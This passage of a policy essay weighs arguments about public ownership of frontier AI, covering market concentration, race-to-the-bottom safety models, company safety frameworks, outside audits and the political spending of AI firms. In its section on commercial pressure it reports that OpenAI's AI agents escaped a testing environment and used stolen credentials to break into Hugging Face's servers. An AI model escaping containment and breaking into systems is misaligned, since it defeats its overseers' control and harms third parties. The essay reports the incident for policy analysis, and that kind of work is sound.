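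This dependence divides control between developers and hyperscalers, but both developers are trying to become less dependent. Epoch AI cites reports that each wants to invest in its own compute, and Anthropic has begun building dedicated infrastructure to replace its short-term rentals. If they succeed, the companies that use the most compute will also own more of it.

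## Whether concentration would persist under any owner

Whether control of frontier AI will stay in a few hands, as premise 1 forecasts, depends on why it is concentrated now. If the cause is how particular companies behave, new owners or stricter laws might change that. If the cause is the cost of training a frontier model, a government that bought every AI developer would face the same cost.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, wrote that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead at the time. A little over a year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 developers with models that had overtaken the original GPT-4, and competition was so fierce that prices barely covered the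 cost of running the models. They still thought the market had a strong tendency towards concentration.

### What concentrates the market

Training is a fixed cost that a developer pays before serving its first customer, and it is the same for a thousand customers as for a billion. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that spending on such training had roughly tripled each year. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing, and each answer is cheap to produce. The average cost per answer therefore falls as the number of customers grows, so the developer with the most customers can afford to charge the least. The same model can also copyedit a report, plan a holiday and check code, which spreads the training cost over many industries.

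Scarce inputs add to this advantage. A newcomer needs chips, which the leaders have often already reserved, and people who know how to use them. According to Korinek and Vipra, researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a newcomer usually has to hire from the leaders and pay a premium.

Success can also reinforce itself, because users' conversations supply training data and their subscriptions pay for more compute, and both can improve the next model. The data effect is probably weak. Korinek and Vipra do not think user data is the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can even favour a firm that is behind, if each extra batch is worth much less than the last. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning,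 in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. For that, a developer needs well-designed problems more than a large audience. But their argument does not weaken the revenue effect, since working through such problems still takes a great deal of compute.

Customers may also stay with their current provider out of habit. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes business customers who depend on one provider because they have built their data and tools around its model, though software that routes each request to the most suitable model may reduce this dependence. Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* puts the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in consumer use at around 85 percent in 2025 and roughly 91 percent in 2026. These figures come from a consultancy and show only one year of change, and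 the rise could just as easily reflect better products as habit.

The last force is specific to AI. A developer with a better internal model can use it to build the next one sooner, and so pull further ahead each time. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could lead to a large monopoly if further progress does not become harder too quickly. In 2024 they cited Google's announcement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, but open-weight models still follow within months, so no developer has yet built a lead that rivals can't close. If one did, past evidence about how fast rivals catch up would be of little use.

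### How many firms a market can support

A standard model of market entry shows how fixed costs limit the number of competitors. Suppose *n* firms sell identical products. Each pays a fixed cost *F* to enter and *c* for every unit it sells. No buyer will pay more than *a*. The market has *S* customers, each of whom buys one more unit every time the price falls by one. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given.

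In equilibrium, the price exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1), and each firm earns S × [(a − c)/(n + 1)]² before paying its fixed cost. Firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover *F*. Setting the two equal gives

n + 1 = (a − c)√(S/F).

The table uses a − c = 10 throughout. When the formula gives a fractional number of firms, the table rounds it down, because one more entrant would lose money.

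| Case | S/F | n + 1 | Firms | Price above unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Fixed cost quadruples | 0.0625 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Fixed cost and market both quadruple | 0.25 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Market doubles, fixed cost unchanged | 0.5 | 7.1 | 6 | 1.4 |

Training costs can therefore rise enormously without reducing the number of firms, provided the market grows as fast. If the market grows while training costs stay the same, the number of firms rises, but more slowly than the market. Doubling the market adds only two firms to the original four, because each entrant lowers the price, so every firm needs more sales to recover its fixed cost.

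Much of the disagreement among economists is about the ratio of market size to fixed cost, S/F. Korinek and Vipra think rising investment requirements are quickly reducing the number of developers a market of a given size can support, while growing capabilities enlarge the market, and they find it unclear which effect will be larger. Goldstein and Salib think the fixed cost is already small relative to the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion a year for answering users' requests and more than $13 billion of expected revenue in 2025. This comparison probably understates the fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training costs usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Developers also have to replace their models every few months. The fixed cost of staying at the frontier must therefore be well above the cost of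 one training run, but below the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend in 2026, since part of that money goes toward serving customers.

The model treats *F* as given, but AI developers decide how much to spend on training, and a larger market makes a better model worth more. Growth in *S* may therefore raise *F* too, leaving no room for newcomers. But the model also assumes identical products, and customers who care about differences between products can keep several developers in business. Goldstein and Salib observe that some people prefer Claude's manner, while ChatGPT may solve a problem that Claude cannot. The model also assumes that one firm can serve any number of customers at the same unit cost. In practice, a developer that runs out of chips has to turn customers away, and a rival can serve them.

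The model also leaves out time. A follower that waits a year pays a lower fixed cost than the leader did, and investors may fund losses for years in the hope of backing the survivor. Korinek and Vipra recall that many digital platforms went through such a period in the early 2000s, before the losses became unsustainable and one or a few firms remained. There could therefore be more developers today than will last. The formula is useful for seeing whether a change makes the market more or less concentrated, but it is not precise enough to predict that exactly four developers will survive.

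### What would follow if concentration lasted

Some critics conclude that public ownership would only change who holds the monopoly. They are right that it would not add decision-makers, and a state that merged several developers into one would reduce their number. But a new owner could set a different price. In the second row of the table, the single private firm charges 5 above its unit cost and sells 5 units to each customer. A public firm that only had to cover its costs could charge 2 above unit cost and sell 8, which is what customers got from four competing firms before the fixed cost rose. The criticism is more persuasive about control rights than about prices. One organisation would still decide what to train and which uses to refuse, and the public would gain only if it could hold that organisation to account.

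Supporters of public ownership draw nearly the opposite conclusion. If frontier AI is a natural monopoly, competing companies waste money by each paying for the same training, and one of them is likely to end up with a private monopoly anyway. Governments have faced this problem with railways, telephones and electricity. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes adapting the American law developed to regulate those industries. One tool is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, prohibited American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they held a stake, so they had no reason to favour their own freight over a competitor's. Other rules require a company to serve all customers on equal terms, or let a regulator set its prices.

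Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss cooperatives and public options, which are publicly provided services that compete with private ones. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures often restricted shareholders' voting rights in canal, railway and bank monopolies to give more power to the customers who owned shares. Those companies worked rather like consumer cooperatives. A modern counterpart might be a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government jointly own.

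Most of these tools, however, leave the existing owners in place. Natural monopoly is a reason to limit private power over prices and access, and utility regulation is one well-tried way to do that. Anyone who uses natural monopoly to justify public ownership still has to show why regulation would fail in AI, which is premise 3.

Goldstein and Salib object that utility regulation suits industries whose product is already well understood. A regulator that sets quality standards for a single approved supplier has to know what a good AI model will look like, and even leading researchers disagree about that. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They also cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest when firms face some competition but can still profit from what they invent. On this view, duplicated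 training costs are worth bearing, and the best response even to a natural monopoly might be to do nothing for now.

This is a good objection to a government-approved monopoly developer. It has less force against a rule that cloud companies must rent chips to competing developers on equal terms, because a regulator can enforce that rule without predicting how AI will develop. Goldstein and Salib exclude chips and cloud computing from their analysis, and they agree that those markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. Yet compute fits the textbook definition of natural monopoly less well than models do. Chips, unlike model weights, cannot be copied, so serving more customers means buying more chips. The case for treating compute as a utility therefore has to rest mainly on its owners' power over developers who need it.

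Critics expect break-ups to waste resources or speed up a race between developers. The entry model supports the first worry if fixed costs are so high that the market can support only one firm. Splitting that firm into four would leave each successor earning a quarter of its fixed cost, so they would lose money until most closed or merged. If the market can support several developers, the duplicated spending funds a variety of research that a single developer might never try.

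A break-up could instead separate cloud companies from the businesses that develop and sell models, as Narechania and Sitaraman suggest. Google's cloud business would then have no model of its own to favour, and Google DeepMind would keep its whole training programme, so the split would not duplicate training costs. Separation also has drawbacks. Korinek and Vipra note that a company that makes both a product and its main input can avoid charging two profit margins and may coordinate the two more easily. Vertical separation would not necessarily add frontier developers to the race, though cheaper access to chips might attract some.

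### Whether capability will disperse anyway

Other writers expect concentration to disappear without intervention. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) forecasts a market like the electricity grid, with many suppliers, prices close to cost and most of the value going to users. Some of the evidence fits this forecast. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price point rose from two to eight over three years.

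These figures show a lively market, but they do not show eight rivals at the frontier of capability, since a developer can join that group by selling a modest model very cheaply. The OECD notes that the cost of using AI may rise even as the price per token (a short piece of text) falls, because AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots do. It also expects the structural risks to competition to grow, because chips, data and skills remain concentrated and the same firms operate at several levels of the industry.

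Falling training costs are the best reason to expect dispersal. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of capability every eight months. They add that each further improvement takes many times more compute than the last, so a follower that accepts a slightly worse model can spend far less. Their main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024. V3 was well ahead of GPT-4, the best model of 2023, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. They concede that the $5 million excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible, but reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research.

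On the eight-month estimate, a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $600 million six months later and $125 million after two years. A developer that catches up in six months at a small fraction of the leader's cost must therefore be saving money in other ways. Leaders can also use the better methods and spend what they save on a still more capable model. Falling costs therefore let more developers reach each capability after a delay, but do not necessarily bring more of them to the frontier.

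Distillation is one of those other ways. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. This saves money because the leader has already paid for the long search that produced good answers, and imitating a good answer takes less compute than discovering it.

A distilled model depends on a better one to learn from. The leader can make copying harder by limiting how many questions an account may ask, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning or keeping its best model inside the company. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents, and it would also deprive distillers of outputs to train on. Developers pay to build frontier models partly because they can charge more until others catch up. If distillation shortened that period to a few weeks,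 fewer companies might think the investment worthwhile. There could then be fewer frontier developers than before, even though models a little behind the frontier would be plentiful.

Even competition on price would not settle premise 1. Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible world in 2045 in which four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds its profit margin to about 1 percent, so customers get a good deal. Although none has market power in the economist's sense, their four boards of directors control a large share of the world's work, and Goldstein and Salib call such companies "immensely powerful".

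### What competition law could do

Competition authorities can block mergers, punish abuse of a dominant position and sometimes break companies up, but they cannot reduce the cost of training a frontier model. Their methods also assume that companies combine in recognisable ways. Korinek and Vipra recount that in March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. In each case the larger company got much of what an acquisition would have brought without formally acquiring the start-up.

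Slowness is another weakness. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", but Korinek and Vipra point out that a company must meet the criteria for three years before the rules apply. The lead in AI can change hands several times in that period. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore prefer rules that prevent harm to lawsuits that follow it. The OECD warns that early action may hamper innovation and that late action may come after concentration has set in.

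Authorities could do the most good by keeping inputs and customers within reach of smaller firms. They could forbid exclusive contracts between cloud companies and developers, or require common technical standards so that businesses could switch models without rewriting their software. Korinek and Vipra also consider requiring leading developers to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools, which would weaken the intelligence feedback loop. They warn that such openness may become too dangerous as models grow more capable. These measures might well keep the number of frontier developers from falling from four to one, but they seem much less likely to raise it to forty.

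### Open weights for people without compute

An open-weight model is useful only to someone who can run it. Most people can run small models. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studies llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The program can run models whose weights have been compressed, for example to 4 bits each. At that precision, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits in a laptop's memory, but a model with a trillion weights would need about 500 gigabytes.

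Even people who run a model at home depend to some extent on companies. Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 changes to the code of a program for running models locally and found that individual volunteers' share of the work fell from about 65 percent in the earliest months to about 30 percent by 2026. Chip makers contributed much of the code that supports their own hardware, and Nvidia's chips received the most attention. In February 2026 the program's founding team joined the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Lee and colleagues conclude that local use has widened participation while control has shifted towards hardware companies and Hugging Face. This control is looser than a cloud company's, though, because the code is open and dissatisfied users can copy it and develop their own version.

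People who want to run a larger model usually have to rent chips. Open weights help them, since several cloud companies can offer the same model and compete on price, and no developer can withdraw it. But the rent goes to the owners of the chips. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that open models do not change concentration in hardware and cloud computing, and that cloud companies can profit from work others have given away. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a paid database service based on the open-source database MongoDB.

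*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* concludes from this dependence that open weights and public compute work better together. Open weights alone leave power with whoever owns the chips, while a public computing centre that offered only closed models would make whoever allocates access the gatekeeper. Even with both policies, a group would need far more compute to train its own frontier model than to run someone else's.

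## Whether private competition makes AI less safe

Premise 2 holds that concentrated private control leads to unsafe or dystopian outcomes. The usual safety argument for it is about competition between the few developers at the frontier. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes researchers, chips and weeks of work, and a rival may release something better in the meantime. The first developer to reach a new capability can use it to win customers and raise money, but if something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. So even a manager who cares about safety may do less safety work than she would without rivals.

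Some of the industry's leaders accept much of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with that claim but little else in the essay, because he does not think companies competing for market share and investors' money should police themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that developers who ignore safety altogether may win the race, in which case good intentions at most companies would not be enough.

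Competition can also reward safety. Amodei says Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top", in which companies try to outdo each other on safety, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Customers punish some failures, as when a business drops an AI agent that deletes its files. But few customers can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and most victims of such a weapon would not be customers, so the market probably rewards reliability much more than protection against catastrophe.

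### How a race lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple mathematical model of the argument in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

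A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *es*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team loses *e* when the success belongs to someone else. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

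es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous. A higher *µ* means that skill and resources matter more than cutting corners. Doubling *µ* would reduce the risk with five teams to 60 percent.

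Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. The table applies their formulas with *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can respond to their position. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so the risk rises as the race gets closer. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, but when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, a larger field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. At *µ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls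 from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race with a single winner. In frontier AI, the lead has changed hands several times, and developers can learn from accidents that fall short of disaster. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support for the mechanism. People played a game in which unsafe development was faster, and they chose it more often when they were behind. Their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done.

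### Racing without profit

The derivation does not require shareholders. Enmity could represent lost profits or, equally, a government's fear of what another government would do with the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons in programmes that their governments controlled. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that powerful countries should race to build AI as capable as people. On that view, the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper rejects the view, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

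Publicly owned rivals could therefore cut corners for the same reasons as private ones. If a government bought five developers and kept them as competing agencies, the number of teams would not change. Merging them into one national project would end the domestic race, but a race with other countries might remain, and governments might be more hostile to each other than companies are. That hostility could offset the benefit of having fewer teams. In the last column of the table, two teams with enmity of 1 carry the same 67 percent risk as five teams with enmity of 0.5.

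Profit could still matter by making the prize larger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The race covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay gives safety researchers time to learn, but it also postpones the payoff and lets rivals get ahead. Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a company will accept it:

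3 × 0.25% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

The 0.25 percent is the monthly loss from waiting. Gan multiplies it by three because each company counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds. The 7.5 percent comes from the competition for commercial leadership. Under a common rule that slowed all three companies equally, no company would pull ahead or fall behind, and the required reduction would be only 0.25 percent. In Gan's baseline, racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent.

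Gan's model supports public ownership better than Armstrong's does. When Gan halves the weight of the prize, each company cuts the share of compute it devotes to capability research from 50 percent to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. A public owner that cared little about commercial leadership might behave the same way, but one that wanted to beat another country would have a new prize to compete for. There are also ways to shrink the prize without changing the owner, such as the profit-sharing pledge that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies with Armstrong's model.

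Gan's numbers illustrate the incentives but don't measure them. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. If the chance starts at 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the contest accounts for less of the difference. If it starts below about 12 percent, even the strongest contest can't explain the assumed racing speed, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

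In both models, more competitors usually mean more danger. So a break-up that reduced concentration might well worsen racing, which is a problem for anyone who objects to both.

### Commercial pressure in practice

OpenAI, a leading developer, paused some training after a serious accident in 2026, despite this pressure. In July, it revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI later wrote that it had also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

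The pauses are evidence that a private developer can put safety ahead of speed, though they came after the break-in, and that doing so is expensive. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was so short of compute at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so safety may not have been its only reason to want a slower pace. Altman said publicly that a shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

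Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, replied that Coxon was right and estimated the chance of this happening within ten years at above 10 percent. Trent (2026), who recounts the exchange in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, suspects that such warnings serve as marketing for Anthropic. Coxon's resignation shows how worried some insiders are, but it does not show that competition is the cause.

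OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers bears more directly on commercial pressure. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Another, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public record does not establish who is right. Even on OpenAI's account, the company decides which information its safety staff may share with an outside investigator.

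The effect of competition is clearer in the companies' safety frameworks, where they promise certain safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic originally committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with one that depends partly on where its competitors stand.

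Gan's model helps explain the retreat. If one company slows down as much as a common rule would require, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. The cautious company also gives up most of its chance of leading. A conditional promise is therefore a reasonable response to the incentives, but it is a weak safeguard because two companies that make one can each wait for the other.

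### The dispute over capability limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers escape this trap by adopting common limits on capability and promising not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested perplexity as a shared measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower scores, so each limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

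Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea a week later. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. But Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

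Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own results and supported the search for shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A perplexity score describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The score leaves out what the model gains when developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning.

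That gap is a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone, and Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. By publishing, both companies also gave information to their competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In Armstrong's model, that kind of knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and rivals who want to enforce a limit need that knowledge.

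An agreement between competitors to slow down also has a legal problem, because it may look like a cartel. Gan thinks authorities could distinguish a safety standard from an agreement on prices or output, but concedes that an exemption might do some harm. A government could avoid this problem by setting the limit itself.

### Licensing and liability

A licensing law could require developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model, and the regulator could withdraw the licence if a developer broke its conditions. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further, proposing principles for legislation that include evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit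 to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The speed limit matters most if the race models are right, because it would bind every developer at once. The timing of a licence also matters, because the model that escaped from OpenAI was unreleased, and a law that covered only releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Licensing may also protect leading developers from newcomers who cannot afford the tests. Trent says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat".

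The United States has not tried such a system for frontier models. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House presented its AI policy in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Defenders of premise 3 can fairly cite this as a sign that governments are reluctant to regulate, but it does not show that a binding licence would fail. A government that will not license AI companies also seems unlikely to nationalise them to slow them down.

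Liability lets a court make a developer pay for harm it caused, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to take care beforehand. The aim is to create the situation assumed in *To regulate or not* (2019), a race model in which the risk of ignoring safety falls on the developer that ignores it. Liability suits accidents with identifiable victims and a solvent defendant, but it suits catastrophes poorly and offers nothing against extinction. Amodei has warned of a swarm of AI agents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $500 billion and the developer could pay $100 billion, it would bear only a fifth of the cost. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers were willing to cover the rest.

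### Outside audits and the White House Accord

An auditor can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to disclose, but it can compel only what its contract or the law allows. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually wide access to Anthropic's internal information and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, however, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

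Competition therefore limited what the public could learn from the audit, even though the company cooperated. A public owner with no rivals would have less reason to redact, though a government might keep the same facts secret for national security reasons. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. These evaluators could notice a problem sooner than a visiting auditor, but someone else would still have to act on it.

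The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside audits to most of the American industry. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed it on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
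- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

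It is too early to judge the audits themselves, but the accord has a gap because it does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan estimates that if every company raised the share of compute it used for safety from 5 to 25 percent without such a limit, the companies would also put more into capability research, at their customers' expense, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, Gan estimates it would fall to 4 percent. Gan also notes that the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, and Chinese developers have not signed it.

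### Foundations and trusts

Mission-based corporate forms are meant to change what a company's directors want without changing who receives most of the profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This allows a board to put safety first but hardly compels it to, because outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce the purpose.

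The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and since the company's restructuring in October 2025 the foundation's safety committee has had the authority to halt the release of a model. This is substantial formal authority, but OpenAI's earlier non-profit board also had great legal power. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Despite its legal power, the board could not run the company without its employees and funding.

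Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust has not yet had a public confrontation with investors like the one at OpenAI. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could make such a confrontation more likely by bringing in many shareholders who want growth. Even if the trust ordered a slowdown and prevailed, Anthropic's rivals would be free to continue.

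## Whether concentrated ownership would undermine democracy

The dystopian half of premise 2 is that AI's owners could take political power from everyone else. Owners could do this by influencing elected governments, by making governments less dependent on their citizens, or by overthrowing them. The evidence for these routes varies widely. AI companies already spend heavily on elections, but no one is known to have used AI to take over a country.

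### Influence over elected governments

AI companies and their investors lobby lawmakers, fund election campaigns and decide where to put data centres and jobs. This undermines democracy only if it gives them more influence than other groups can match and they use that influence to defeat rules that most voters want. Their choice of where to invest also gives them structural power. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the political economist Susan Strange's definition of structural power, which is the power to shape the framework within which others act rather than to influence a particular decision.

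Furendal argues for going beyond regulation mainly because companies could use this power to weaken the rules. Redistributing AI profits would leave that power in place, whereas collective ownership would include elected representatives in the company's investment decisions. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, likewise holds that nobody can make the industry accountable without confronting the power of its largest firms. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to keep Big Tech in check.

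Yet AI money did badly in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums, put $79 million into 68 congressional races. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

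The industry was also divided. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, a sign that they had realised how unpopular AI had become.

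Defeats like these don't prove that the companies lack influence. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where a donation cannot change who wins but may earn the winner's goodwill. The companies could also afford to spend far more, since $79 million is less than Anthropic spent on compute on an average day that summer. They may not need campaign money at all. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that AI companies could use their own systems to sway public opinion, and cites one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site attacking its critics.

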